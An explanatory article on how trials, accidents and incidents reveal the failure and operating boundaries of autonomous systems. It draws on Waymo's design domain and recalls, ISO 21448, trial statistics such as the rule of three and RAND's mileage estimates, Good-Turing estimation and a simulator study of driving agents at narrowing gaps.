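# How trials, accidents and incidents show where autonomous systems fail

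## What an operating boundary is and why it has to be found by experience

Autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, delivery drones, warehouse robots and some surgical robots, carry out physical tasks without a person steering each movement. Each works reliably under some conditions and fails under others, and its developers can rarely tell from the design where the boundary lies. The fullest record of how people find that boundary comes from driverless cars.

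On 20 April 2026 an empty robotaxi run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Cars like it had completed millions of trips on ordinary roads. The software detected the water, slowed the car and drove on, as Waymo reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. A report of this kind is a software recall, a defect notice that the company remedies with a software update or a limit on use.

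A machine's "limits" can mean its failure boundary, its operating boundary or its operational design domain. The *failure boundary* is the set of conditions at which the system's chance of success drops below a chosen level. It exists whether or not anyone knows where it is. Waymo's notice covers driving systems produced since March 2022, so by the company's own account the weakness was there well before the flood that led to the notice. The *operating boundary* is the limit that a developer or regulator sets on the system's use to keep it on the safe side of the failure boundary. The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is a written description of the conditions the developer designed the system to work in, such as roads, speeds, weather and time of day.

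A developer can set the operating boundary too wide because the failure boundary is closer than anyone supposed. Setting it too narrow rules out useful service and keeps the machine away from conditions in which its developers would learn more.

### A written domain: Waymo in California

California's ODDs are useful examples because they are public. State rules define an ODD by intention, as the domain in which a system "is designed to properly operate". The manufacturer writes the ODD, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants a permit once it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company must apply again before it expands the territory. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides, describes this procedure. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) includes the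 version of its ODD that the DMV approved in November 2025, summarized below.

| Heading | Conditions |
| --- | --- |
| Roads | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots, driveways |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain, fog and other conditions, but no driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the roadway |
| Time | All hours of day and night |
| Area | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento |
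| Adjustable limits | Waymo may restrict some or all cars by time of day, road feature, weather or area |

Apart from the map, the written boundary firmly excludes only snow and ice. It does not rule out a flooded road with a 40 mph limit, or mention power cuts, stopped school buses or police officers waving traffic through.

The document has grown by adding territory. In December 2022 it covered San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County. The DMV added parts of the Los Angeles area in January 2024 and more of the Bay Area, including San José, in March 2025, then approved the present map in November 2025. Waymo noted that the last revision changed the geography but not the descriptions of roads, speeds and weather, so the differences between the two latest versions don't show how well the cars cope with heavy rain. San Diego's transit agency did raise a concern about performance, objecting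 that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks and citing a San Francisco power outage in December 2025. CPUC staff set the objection aside because their review covers the company's passenger safety plan, while the DMV judges whether the cars can drive safely.

In the last row of the table, the operating boundary can move inside the ODD. Waymo's moved several times in November 2026, although the ODD that the DMV had approved a year earlier includes "all rain". Heavy rain flooded San Francisco streets, one Waymo car blocked a flooded intersection while another sat disabled on a flooded boulevard, and the company suspended its Bay Area service, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. The following Monday, Waymo paused service again before expected storms and coastal flooding (Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco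 storms*, 2026).

Regulators also move the boundary. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that on 11 November the DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in the state, the first type of road listed in the ODD, after some of them drove into active construction zones. Waymo's recall filings use the term "approved scope of operation" for the conditions in which its cars may drive at a given moment. After the April flood, Waymo narrowed that scope the same day through weather controls and changes to the cars' maps.

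### A slope, with a line drawn across it

A system's chance of success usually falls gradually as conditions worsen, rather than dropping at a sharp boundary. The conditions also interact. The invented figures below give the chance that an imaginary car drives one mile without an error.

| Road surface | 25 mph | 40 mph | 65 mph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry | 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.95% |
| Light rain | 99.98% | 99.95% | 99.80% |
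| Heavy rain | 99.90% | 99.50% | 97.00% |
| Standing water | 99.00% | 90.00% | 60.00% |

If the required level is 99.9%, the car is good enough at any speed in the dry, up to 40 mph in light rain, and only at 25 mph in heavy rain. If the requirement drops to 99%, the operating boundary expands to include light rain at 65 mph, heavy rain at 40 mph and standing water at 25 mph, even though the car hasn't changed. Somebody has to choose the level before "where does it fail?" has a single answer.

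The interaction between speed and rain matters more than the effect of either alone. On a dry road, going from 25 to 65 mph raises failures from 1 to 5 per 10,000 miles. At 25 mph, going from dry to heavy rain raises them from 1 to 10. If the two effects simply added up, heavy rain at 65 mph would produce 14 failures per 10,000 miles. The table has 300, more than twenty times as many. A tester who tried high speed only on dry roads and rain only at low speed, and added the effects, would badly underestimate how often the imaginary car fails at high speed in heavy rain.

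Real systems face many more than two conditions. For a car, these include glare, road markings, traffic and the depth of a puddle. For a warehouse arm, they include the weight and gloss of the packages and how tightly they are packed in the bin. For a drone, they include wind, load and battery temperature. Ten conditions with four settings each make a grid of 4^10 cells, a little over a million, and the result in each cell is still an average over all the conditions nobody thought to list.

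### The four areas of ISO 21448

A table with a million cells is too large to fill in, so developers sort situations into broader groups. The car industry's scheme comes from ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", which covers danger from a system in which nothing has broken. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers faults in the electronics and software. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2019), the forerunner of the present standard, gives an example. A detection algorithm classifies a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, then discards the detection because the person is moving too fast for a pedestrian. Every part has worked as specified, but the car now has no record of a person in the road.

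The 2019 text divides driving scenarios by whether developers know of them and whether the system handles them safely, and gives each group a different treatment:

- Known safe scenarios: developers keep this group as large as they can and try to enlarge it.
- Known unsafe scenarios: developers measure the risk and shrink the group to an acceptable size, either by improving the system or by restricting its use. A scenario dealt with in either way joins the known safe group.
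- Unknown unsafe scenarios: developers hunt for these with as much effort as is reasonable. Each one they find becomes a known unsafe scenario, and they can then work on it.
- Unknown safe scenarios: the text names this group for completeness and makes no further use of it.

The 2022 standard keeps the four areas but uses the terms "hazardous" and "not hazardous" for scenarios, according to the list in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality for Automated Driving Systems* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025).

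Engineers test the two unsafe groups of scenarios differently. They can stage a scenario that is on the list, repeat it and count the outcomes. They hope to find the missing ones through long drives, simulation and deliberate attempts to provoke trouble. When they have done enough of both, they argue that the unsafe groups are now so small that a car will rarely encounter a scenario from either. In these terms, an operating boundary is a restriction on use that makes cars less likely to encounter unsafe scenarios. A company that keeps its cars off the road during floods has not made them any better at handling water, but they will seldom encounter that unsafe scenario.

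The scheme has two weaknesses. The first is that "safe" and "unsafe" are yes-or-no labels for something that varies by degree, so they depend on the same choice of level as the table above. The second is harder to fix. ISO suggests picturing the size of each area as the share of scenarios that fall into it, but nobody has listed all the scenarios, so nobody can measure that share directly. Any claim that the unknown unsafe group is small has to rest on indirect evidence, mostly on how long and how hard people have looked without finding anything new.

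### Why study of the design is not enough

Some of the failure boundary follows from the design. The braking distance of a car is roughly v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ the grip between tyre and road and g the acceleration of gravity. At 40 mph, or 17.9 metres a second, a car with a grip of 0.7 on a dry road needs about 23 metres. If rain cuts the grip to 0.4, it needs about 41. An engineer can work this out before the car is built and set a speed limit for rain accordingly. But the formula starts from the moment the brakes go on, so it assumes the car has already recognised something to brake for.

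Learned components handle recognition. Developers fit them to large sets of examples instead of writing out rules, so no line of code specifies how much rain will stop the system from detecting a pedestrian. Patel and colleagues name two ways in which such components go wrong: they may react unpredictably to events unlike those in the training data, and they may treat two nearly identical inputs differently. The second is the bigger problem for finding a boundary, because success under one set of conditions is then weaker evidence of success under similar ones. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), the current standard, likewise singles out machine learning when it lists how a fault-free system can become dangerous.

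Combinations of conditions can cause trouble even when each part of a system's behaviour makes sense alone. In July 2026 Waymo recalled its software because cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this partly to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The defect lay in how the software weighed that sensible aim against another in a particular place, so an engineer reviewing either aim alone could easily miss it.

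No ODD specifies exactly how other people will behave. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reports that one Waymo car obeyed a police officer who was directing traffic at an intersection. Something then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo filed a recall over it in November 2026. A designer can foresee hand signals, but would need unusual imagination, or the event itself, to foresee that a car might see only part of a signal while the person giving it assumes the driver saw all of it.

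Finally, developers revise driving software every few months or more often, and a revision can move the failure boundary in situations they did not intend to affect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that after a 2025 release changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users would do, cars that had stopped for school buses began to set off again too early. Experience with an old version is therefore weaker evidence about a new one. How much weaker is hard to judge and depends on what the developers changed.

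Analysis is still useful. Engineers who ask what could blind each sensor will find real weaknesses with little effort and learn where to focus their tests. But the committee behind the standard evidently did not expect them to find every weakness before release. The 2022 edition has a new clause on the period after customers start using a system, and ISO gives monitoring incidents in the field as an example of what developers should do then.

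### Trials, accidents, incidents and exposure

The experience that reveals an operating boundary comes from trials, accidents and incidents. A *trial* is a run made to learn how the system performs, whether in simulation, on a test site or under supervision in public. An *accident* is an event, in testing or in service, that causes a collision, injury or damage. An *incident* is an event in which the system behaved wrongly or unexpectedly, whether or not harm followed. Some events are both accidents and incidents, but many are only one of the two. A driverless car that passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody has caused an incident but not an accident. If another driver runs into the back of a driverless car that is waiting properly at a red light, that is an accident, even though the automated system did nothing wrong.

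Counts of any of these mean little without *exposure*, the miles, hours or attempts that a system has accumulated under a given condition. A car that fails on ten of a thousand flooded roads is far less reliable there than one that fails on ten of a million. Exposure has to be counted separately for each condition. In January 2026 Waymo reported more than 450,000 paid driverless trips a week across four states, which is a great deal of exposure to city traffic. But only a small fraction of those trips can have met standing water on a fast road, so the total doesn't show how the cars behave there.

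People can use several kinds of evidence to find a failure boundary. Statistical reasoning limits how much a given number of successes can prove. In controlled trials, experimenters vary one condition and hold the others constant. In simulation, they can search thousands of situations and crash the machine as often as they like. In supervised testing, the machine operates among the public with a person ready to take over. Once it is in service, investigators examine individual accidents, companies and regulators change operating limits when the same incident recurs, and analysts compare crash rates across fleets. Much of this later evidence consists of failures that members of the public saw or suffered, so the way developers learn also affects how much people trust the machines.

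## How much a given number of trials can prove

If a warehouse arm picks up 100 parcels in a row without dropping one, its true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be 1%. An arm with a 1% failure rate would still complete 100 picks without a drop about 37% of the time. A rate of 5% is much harder to believe, because such an arm would do so less than once in 150 attempts. The clean run is therefore strong evidence against high failure rates but leaves low ones open, and simple algebra shows roughly where the boundary lies.

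Let p be the chance that one trial fails, and assume that p stays the same from trial to trial and that one result has no effect on the next. The chance that n trials all pass is then (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers treat a failure rate as ruled out if it would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, which puts the line where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. For the arm, that is 3% (the exact answer is 2.95%). With ten trials, the rule gives 30% instead of the exact 26%, so it is cautious for short runs.

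The 95% confidence level means that if the arm's true failure rate were above 3%, 100 trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the arm's rate is below 3%. Calculating that chance also requires an assumption, made before the trials, about how likely different failure rates are.

A good system can easily fail a test of this kind. The imaginary car in the earlier table had to drive 99.9% of its miles without an error, and showing that it could do so in light rain at 40 mph would take 3,000 error-free miles in those conditions. The car's true figure there was 99.95%, comfortably above the requirement, yet it would drive 3,000 miles without an error only about 22% of the time.

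The rule also appears in ISO 21448. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes when it shouldn't. The distance to drive is −ln(α)/A, where A is the highest acceptable rate of false braking and α is the accepted risk of passing a bad system. With α at 5%, that is about 3/A. If the system brakes wrongly before the end, it fails the test. The engineers can't then extend the test, because a tester who extends every test that goes badly will eventually pass a bad system. They can allow for some failures, but they have to set the number beforehand. Allowing one failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and allowing two raises it to about 6.3/n.

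### RAND's 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the US research institute RAND, uses this arithmetic to calculate how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. It puts the human rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

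That question required the fewest miles because it assumed a perfect record. They also asked how many miles it would take to measure the cars' rate to within 20%, and how many it would take to have an 80% chance of showing that the cars are safer than people if they really are 20% safer.

| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
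| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To show a rate no worse than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The smaller the improvement, the more miles are needed to prove it. For cars only 5% safer than people, the 11 billion miles become 215 billion. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that RAND and others relied on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few fatal crashes. This matters little for the billions in the table, which correspond to nearly 100 expected deaths, and doesn't affect the 275 million, which is calculated directly from (1 − p)^n. It would matter if someone applied the same formulas to a very safe fleet with three or four recorded deaths.

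Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety". At the time, Google's fleet, which later became Waymo's, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, including about 50 million from April through June. At that pace, the fleet would have passed RAND's figure within the first two weeks of July.

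Whether Waymo's 271.3 million miles were free of deaths depends on which deaths count. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them, according to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Excluding that death gives an upper bound of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above RAND's human figure. Including it raises the bound to 1.75. The human figure includes deaths regardless of fault, so the fairer comparison includes this one. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes on their own. Injuries are far more common, so there are enough miles for fleet-wide crash rates to support meaningful comparisons with human drivers.

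### What a total leaves out

Even a perfect record would give little evidence of where the failure boundary lies. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles through March. Suppose that one mile in 10,000, or 22,000 miles in all, ran beside a closed lane (the share is invented, since nobody outside the company knows it). If the cars had never failed, the rule of three would put the upper bound on their failure rate at about one in 73 million miles overall, but one in 7,300 miles beside closed lanes.

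An average can also hide failures that did happen. If the cars failed three times, always beside a closed lane, the fleet's overall rate would be one failure in 73 million miles. Someone who kept a separate count for closed lanes would see one in 7,300 and stop sending cars there.

The mix of miles matters just as much when the company chooses it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driving-technology company Mobileye, points out that a developer could accumulate "low value" miles on empty roads, where no other road user tests the car's decisions.

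Testing each combination of conditions separately, instead of pooling the results, can take too many trials to be practical. A warehouse arm with eight conditions that matter, each with five levels, has 5^8 = 390,625 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that the arm fails less than 5% of the time in one combination takes 59 trials without a failure, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Showing it for every combination takes about 23 million. At ten seconds per pick, the arm would have to run day and night for a little over seven years. A car on a test track, at five minutes per run, would need about 219 years for the same number of trials.

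After all that work, the tester has shown only that failures are rarer than one in twenty. Showing that they are rarer than one in a thousand would take 2,995 clean trials per combination, more than a billion in total. Even if the arm failed 5% of the time everywhere, about 19,000 of the 390,625 combinations would pass by luck, and a tester who treated every pass as proof would wrongly include those combinations in the arm's operating boundary.

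In practice, engineers leave out combinations that cannot occur and merge those they believe are alike. They also assume an arm that can handle 2-kilogram and 4-kilogram parcels can handle 3-kilogram ones, which is usually sensible but less safe with learned components. In simulation, testers can choose new trials close to the conditions where earlier ones went badly. All of these methods replace trials with assumptions about how conditions relate, so the results are only as reliable as those assumptions.

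### The curse of rarity

Having too many combinations is known as the curse of dimensionality. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that driverless cars also face a separate problem. The events that matter for safety are so rare that most of the data contain almost no information about them, however many miles the cars drive. If a fleet had fatal crashes at the same rate as human drivers, it would have about one every 100 million miles.

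Liu and Feng's main result concerns training. Developers improve a learned driving system by running it through many situations, calculating a small adjustment to its parameters for each one, and averaging the adjustments. Suppose one situation in a million is dangerous enough to carry useful information about safety. The adjustments from the other 999,999 would cancel out in an infinitely large sample, but in a real one they leave noise that can obscure the useful part. Liu and Feng compare this ordinary average with one that counts the adjustments from uneventful situations as exactly zero. If uneventful situations are as noisy as dangerous ones, the variance of the ordinary average is at least 1/ρ times as large, where ρ is the share of dangerous situations. With ρ at one in a million, the developer needs about a million times as many samples for the same precision.

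The assumption about noise is most plausible early in training, before the system has learned to handle ordinary driving, so the factor of a million is best read as an illustration. The direction of the effect is hard to dispute, though, and the effect grows as the system improves, because each repair makes failures rarer and developers learn less from each additional mile.

The natural response is to train and test only on dangerous situations, but developers first have to identify them. Liu and Feng note that the set must include both crashes and near misses, because developers need to know what went right as well as what went wrong. Even a recording of a crash may be mostly uneventful driving until another road user does something strange.

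Another response is to count more frequent events. In California's 2021 testing reports, human drivers took over from the automated system about once in 50,000 miles, or roughly 2,000 times as often per mile as people die in road crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that the link between "almost an accident" and an accident holds for the difficult, rare cases. Their doubt is reasonable, because a car that has learned to avoid the common near misses may look much improved but behave exactly as before in a flood.

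### Estimating what nobody has seen

Testers can estimate how often new kinds of failure will turn up, even though nobody can count the unknown unsafe scenarios of ISO 21448. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts that Alan Turing and I. J. Good found the method while trying to break the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War. Good published it in 1953. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) poses the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws balls one at a time, putting each back, and asks how likely the next ball is to have a colour not yet drawn.

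The Good-Turing estimate is f₁/n, where n is the number of draws so far and f₁ is the number of colours that have come up exactly once. It also works on a fleet's log, with incidents in place of balls. Here is an invented log with 40 entries.

| Kind of incident | Times seen |
| --- | --- |
| Stalled at a traffic light with no power | 11 |
| Blocked a driveway | 8 |
| Braked hard for steam or litter | 7 |
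| Misread a hand signal | 5 |
| Let a passenger out too far from the kerb | 3 |
| Entered a lane closed by cones | 2 |
| Drove into standing water | 1 |
| Stopped on tram tracks | 1 |
| Drove over a fire hose | 1 |
| Drove onto wet concrete | 1 |

Four kinds of incident appear only once among the 40, so the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a kind the company has never seen is about 4/40, or 10%.

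This works because each of the 40 incidents in the log can be compared with the other 39 as if it had happened last. Thirty-six of them match at least one other incident in kind. The flood, the tram tracks, the fire hose and the concrete do not, so each would have surprised someone who had seen only the other 39. Since four of the 40 would have been surprises, roughly one in ten future incidents probably will be too. If the fleet has an incident every 50,000 miles, it should meet a new kind about every 500,000 miles.

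With 40 incidents the estimate is very rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n for n incidents, which means a typical error of about 12 percentage points for this log. With 4,000 incidents it would be a little over 1 point. The estimate also covers all the unseen kinds together, so it doesn't show what they are, how often each occurs or whether the next one will scratch a bumper or kill someone.

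The estimate also depends on how finely incidents are sorted. Splitting the log's five misread hand signals into police officers (2), a road worker, a cyclist and a school crossing guard raises the number of kinds seen once from four to seven, and the estimate from 10% to 17.5%, with no change in the cars. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) estimates the share of real use that falls in states a data set covers fewer than a chosen number of times. In recordings from wearable motion sensors, that share rose when 14 activities were divided into 78 states by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement. With a still finer division, about 95% of use fell in states that the data covered fewer than five times. The paper reports a similar figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. Neither data set comes from robots, and the 95% depends heavily on how finely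 the data were divided, but a fleet operator who sorts incidents also has to choose how finely to divide them.

The method also works only if the next incident comes from the same mixture as the earlier ones. If the company opens in a snowy city, the old log is a poor guide to incidents there. The log also covers only incidents that somebody noticed and wrote down.

### Counting what was known before the trials

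RAND's calculation uses no evidence about the car from before it starts to drive. In practice, its developers have already tested components, run simulations and checked the backup systems. Bayesian inference lets them include this evidence. The assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, called a *prior*, and updates it as the results come in. The choice of prior hardly matters when there are many failures, but it can determine the answer when there are none. An assessor who then chooses a prior for convenience may make the estimate too optimistic without noticing.

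*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) requires only three inputs from the assessor: a goal for the failure rate, a degree of confidence that the car already meets it, and a lower limit that no car can beat, since some failures, such as burst tyres, are unavoidable. Infinitely many priors fit those inputs. The paper proves which of them gives the least reassuring answer after the trials, and uses that one. This method is called *conservative Bayesian inference*. If the trials produce no failures, the least reassuring prior puts all of the confidence exactly at the goal and all of the doubt right at the failure rate the assessor wants to rule out, because failure-free miles take longest to reduce doubt there.

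They apply it to RAND's first question. The goal is a car 100 times safer than a human driver, but the trial only has to show that the car is at least as safe as one. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence means raising the odds to 19 to 1, a factor of about 2.1, which takes 69 million clean miles. An assessor who is only 10% confident starts at 1 to 9 and has to raise the odds by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million. By the same formula, an assessor who starts at even odds would need about 273 million, almost exactly RAND's figure.

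Strong earlier evidence can therefore save 200 million miles if it is sound, but such evidence is hard to get. To have 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers before it has driven on a public road, the assessor needs something like a simple backup system that can bring the car to a safe stop, built without learned components so that engineers can check it by established methods. The calculation also assumes that every mile carries the same, independent chance of a death. It cannot support a claim that the car is safer than the goal, however many miles the car drives without a death. After 43 deaths, the conservative approach needs 79 billion miles to support a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, while RAND's needs about 5 billion. Betschinske and colleagues rated ten ways to cut test mileage, and their marks for Bayesian methods on threats to validity ranged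 from the worst on their scale to the best. They also found that none of the alternatives could fully replace driving on real roads.

### Whether new software restarts the count

These calculations assume that the car doesn't change during testing. The most quoted objection comes from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. People cause a fatal accident about once in a million hours of driving, so if the target is a machine 1,000 times safer, it can cause only one in a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles at 30 mph. By the rule of three, showing this would take 90 billion miles without a fatal accident. Changing "a single line of code" in the planning software would mean starting the testing again, because the change might have introduced a new failure. Old recordings can't rule that out, since a car that drives differently makes the people around it drive differently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues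 propose a formal model of safe driving to replace counting miles, so they have a reason to make counting look hopeless, but their argument doesn't depend on their motives.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly argues that test evidence supports a reliability claim only if it comes from the same version of the software, and that reusing data from earlier versions is probably infeasible for learned components. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) observe in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a fatal crash would lead to a redesign, which could make the data about the crash obsolete.

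Suppose Waymo replaced its software every quarter and could no longer count the miles driven on earlier versions as evidence. At 50 million miles a quarter, the lowest upper bound it could establish for any version's death rate would be 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate, even if nobody had died.

Discarding all the old version's miles seems too harsh, though, because most releases change only a small part of the system. A new route planner, for example, doesn't change how a car's brakes work. The 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues calculates how much the old miles count by adding one more belief, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. If the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, enough for the claim above, and the assessor is certain that the new one is no worse, the new one needs no miles of its own. At 99% confidence it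 needs about 19 million. At 80% it needs about 170 million, more than the 69 million needed for a car assessed from scratch.

That last figure follows from the assessor's starting beliefs, although it looks absurd. An assessor who starts from scratch still has 90% confidence in the design. In the 80% case, the assessor believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one, which is a weaker belief. When engineers can justify fresh confidence in the new version directly, they should use that as well. The figures also show that even a small doubt quickly adds a lot to the testing needed. A 1% doubt about a software release is modest, since the people who approved the 2025 release that led Waymo's cars to set off too early around school buses presumably thought it was an improvement.

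The same calculation applies to a move to a new city, with the old city in place of the old version. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) criticises the "all-or-nothing" habit of either keeping the old evidence or discarding it. In its example of a car driving in one city through different seasons, the earlier evidence is combined with weighted evidence from the new season so that the car needs fewer new miles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes another approach, "confidence bootstrapping". Before release, the developer checks only whether the record so far supports a good chance of no failures over a limited stretch ahead, rather than trying to prove lifetime safety. It deploys the cars in stages to match and uses each stage without failures to justify the next, so few people are exposed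 to the risk early on, when the developer knows least.

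## Controlled trials that vary one condition at a time

If a tester treats each combination of conditions as unrelated to the others, showing that a warehouse arm fails less than 5% of the time takes 59 trials without a failure for every combination. But when a condition lies on a scale, as width, speed and slope do, results at nearby settings are usually related. A robot that gets through a 1.2-metre gap nearly every time will probably get through a 1.3-metre gap at least as often. In a controlled trial, the tester varies one such condition, holds everything else fixed, runs the machine several times at each setting and fits a single curve to all the results, so each run also adds evidence about neighbouring settings.

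### Fitting the curve

Suppose the developers of an imaginary warehouse robot drive it through a gap between two shelves, 20 times at each of nine widths.

| Width of gap (m) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean passes out of 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 18 | 19 | 20 |

Testers commonly fit a logistic curve, an S-shape that climbs from 0 to 1:

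P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(x − m)))

Here x is the width, P(x) is the chance of a clean pass, m is the width at which that chance is 50%, and b is the slope, or how quickly the chance rises around m. Fitting the curve means finding the m and b that make the observed results most likely. For these 180 runs, m is 0.90 metres, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 0.94, and b is about 11 per metre.

Researchers often report m as the boundary because a modest number of runs can locate it well. But at that width the robot fails every other time, so no sensible operator would set the operating boundary there. The width at which the chance of success reaches some higher level p comes from solving the equation for x:

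x = m + ln(p / (1 − p)) / b

Since ln(99) is about 4.6, the 99% point lies 4.6/b beyond the 50% point. For this robot that distance is 0.42 metres, which puts the 99% point at 1.32 metres. The 99.9% point is about 0.2 metres further.

A second robot with the same 50% point, m, but a slope of 46 would reach 99% success at 1.00 metres. In a 1.1-metre gap, the first robot would fail about one time in ten and the second about one time in 10,000.

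The 99% point is also harder to estimate than m, because it depends on the slope as well as on m. Its 95% interval here runs from about 1.2 to 1.45 metres, three times as wide as the interval for m. The estimate relies on the curve having the right shape in a region with almost no failures to fit. On their own, the 20 runs without a failure at 1.3 metres rule out only failure rates above 14%. If the robot's camera dropped out once in 50 runs whatever the width, its success rate would level off at 98%, yet a logistic curve fitted to the table would still give a 99% point. A careful developer would therefore use the curve to choose a limit, say 1.5 metres, and then test that width directly. Showing 99% success there takes 299 runs without a failure, which is practical for one width but tedious for nine.

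Holding everything else fixed lets the developers attribute the failures to the width of the gap. If they had tested the wide gaps in the morning and the narrow ones in the afternoon, a draining battery or a low sun could have produced the same results. Randomizing the order of the runs guards against this.

### Attempting a passage and completing it

A self-driving car can fail at a narrow gap by driving in and hitting something, or by stopping when it would have fitted. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) measured these failures separately for seven driving agents, programs that drive a simulated car. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, they parked a car on each side of the road and narrowed the corridor between the two cars in 12 steps, from 3.64 metres to nothing. The agents' car was 1.84 metres wide, and to allow for mirrors and clearance they counted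 any corridor under 2.30 metres as blocked, which covered the four narrowest. Each agent attempted each width three times.

They fitted two curves for each agent. The *commitment* curve shows how likely the agent is to try to drive through at each width, and the *competence* curve shows how likely it is to get through without touching anything. Where commitment is high and competence is low, the agent keeps attempting a passage it can't complete. The table gives the 50% point of each curve and the results on the blocked widths. The expert is a set of hand-written rules with direct access to data about the simulated scene. The other five agents learned to drive from sensor data.

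| Agent | Commitment, 50% point | Competence, 50% point | Stops in 12 blocked runs | Mean driving score on blocked widths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 3.14 m | 3.14 m | 12 | 37.8 |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 12 | 39.1 |
| TF++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 12 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m | 11 | 39.2 |
| BridgeDrive | Always attempts | 2.90 m | 0 | 36.1 |
| SimLingo | Always attempts | 3.38 m | 0 | 52.2 |

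The expert and TFv6 attempted almost exactly the gaps they could get through, though both were cautious. TFv6 stopped in 8 of its 24 runs at passable widths. BridgeDrive and SimLingo drove on even when the two parked cars closed the road completely, and BridgeDrive pushed one of them as far as 55 metres. The seventh agent, PlanT 2.0, came in three trained versions. The best stopped in three blocked runs, hit a car in six, and drove through a 2.07-metre corridor without contact in the other three. That corridor was wider than the car but narrower than the researchers' limit for a passable gap, so "blocked" partly reflects a safety margin they chose.

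The last column shows the usual benchmark score, which multiplies the share of the route that the agent completes by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. An agent that stops at a blocked road doesn't complete the rest of the route, while one that forces its way through takes a penalty and carries on. SimLingo hit the parked cars in all 12 blocked runs and averaged 52.2, compared with 37.8 to 40.6 for the agents that always stopped. BridgeDrive also hit them every time but averaged only 36.1. The score therefore doesn't consistently favour driving through, but it also doesn't distinguish agents that rightly stop from those that wrongly drive on.

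Bulat and colleagues propose *decision accuracy* to fill that gap. It averages the share of clean passes where passing is possible and the share of stops where it is not. An agent that always stops gets 0.5, and one that always goes gets at most 0.5. They calculated it over three experiments that included cases where stopping was right. One used the parked cars, and the other two were versions of a left turn across oncoming traffic in which they varied the time between cars. The expert scored highest at 0.74, followed by TFv6 at 0.60. BridgeDrive scored lowest at 0.26, despite having the fourth-highest driving score.

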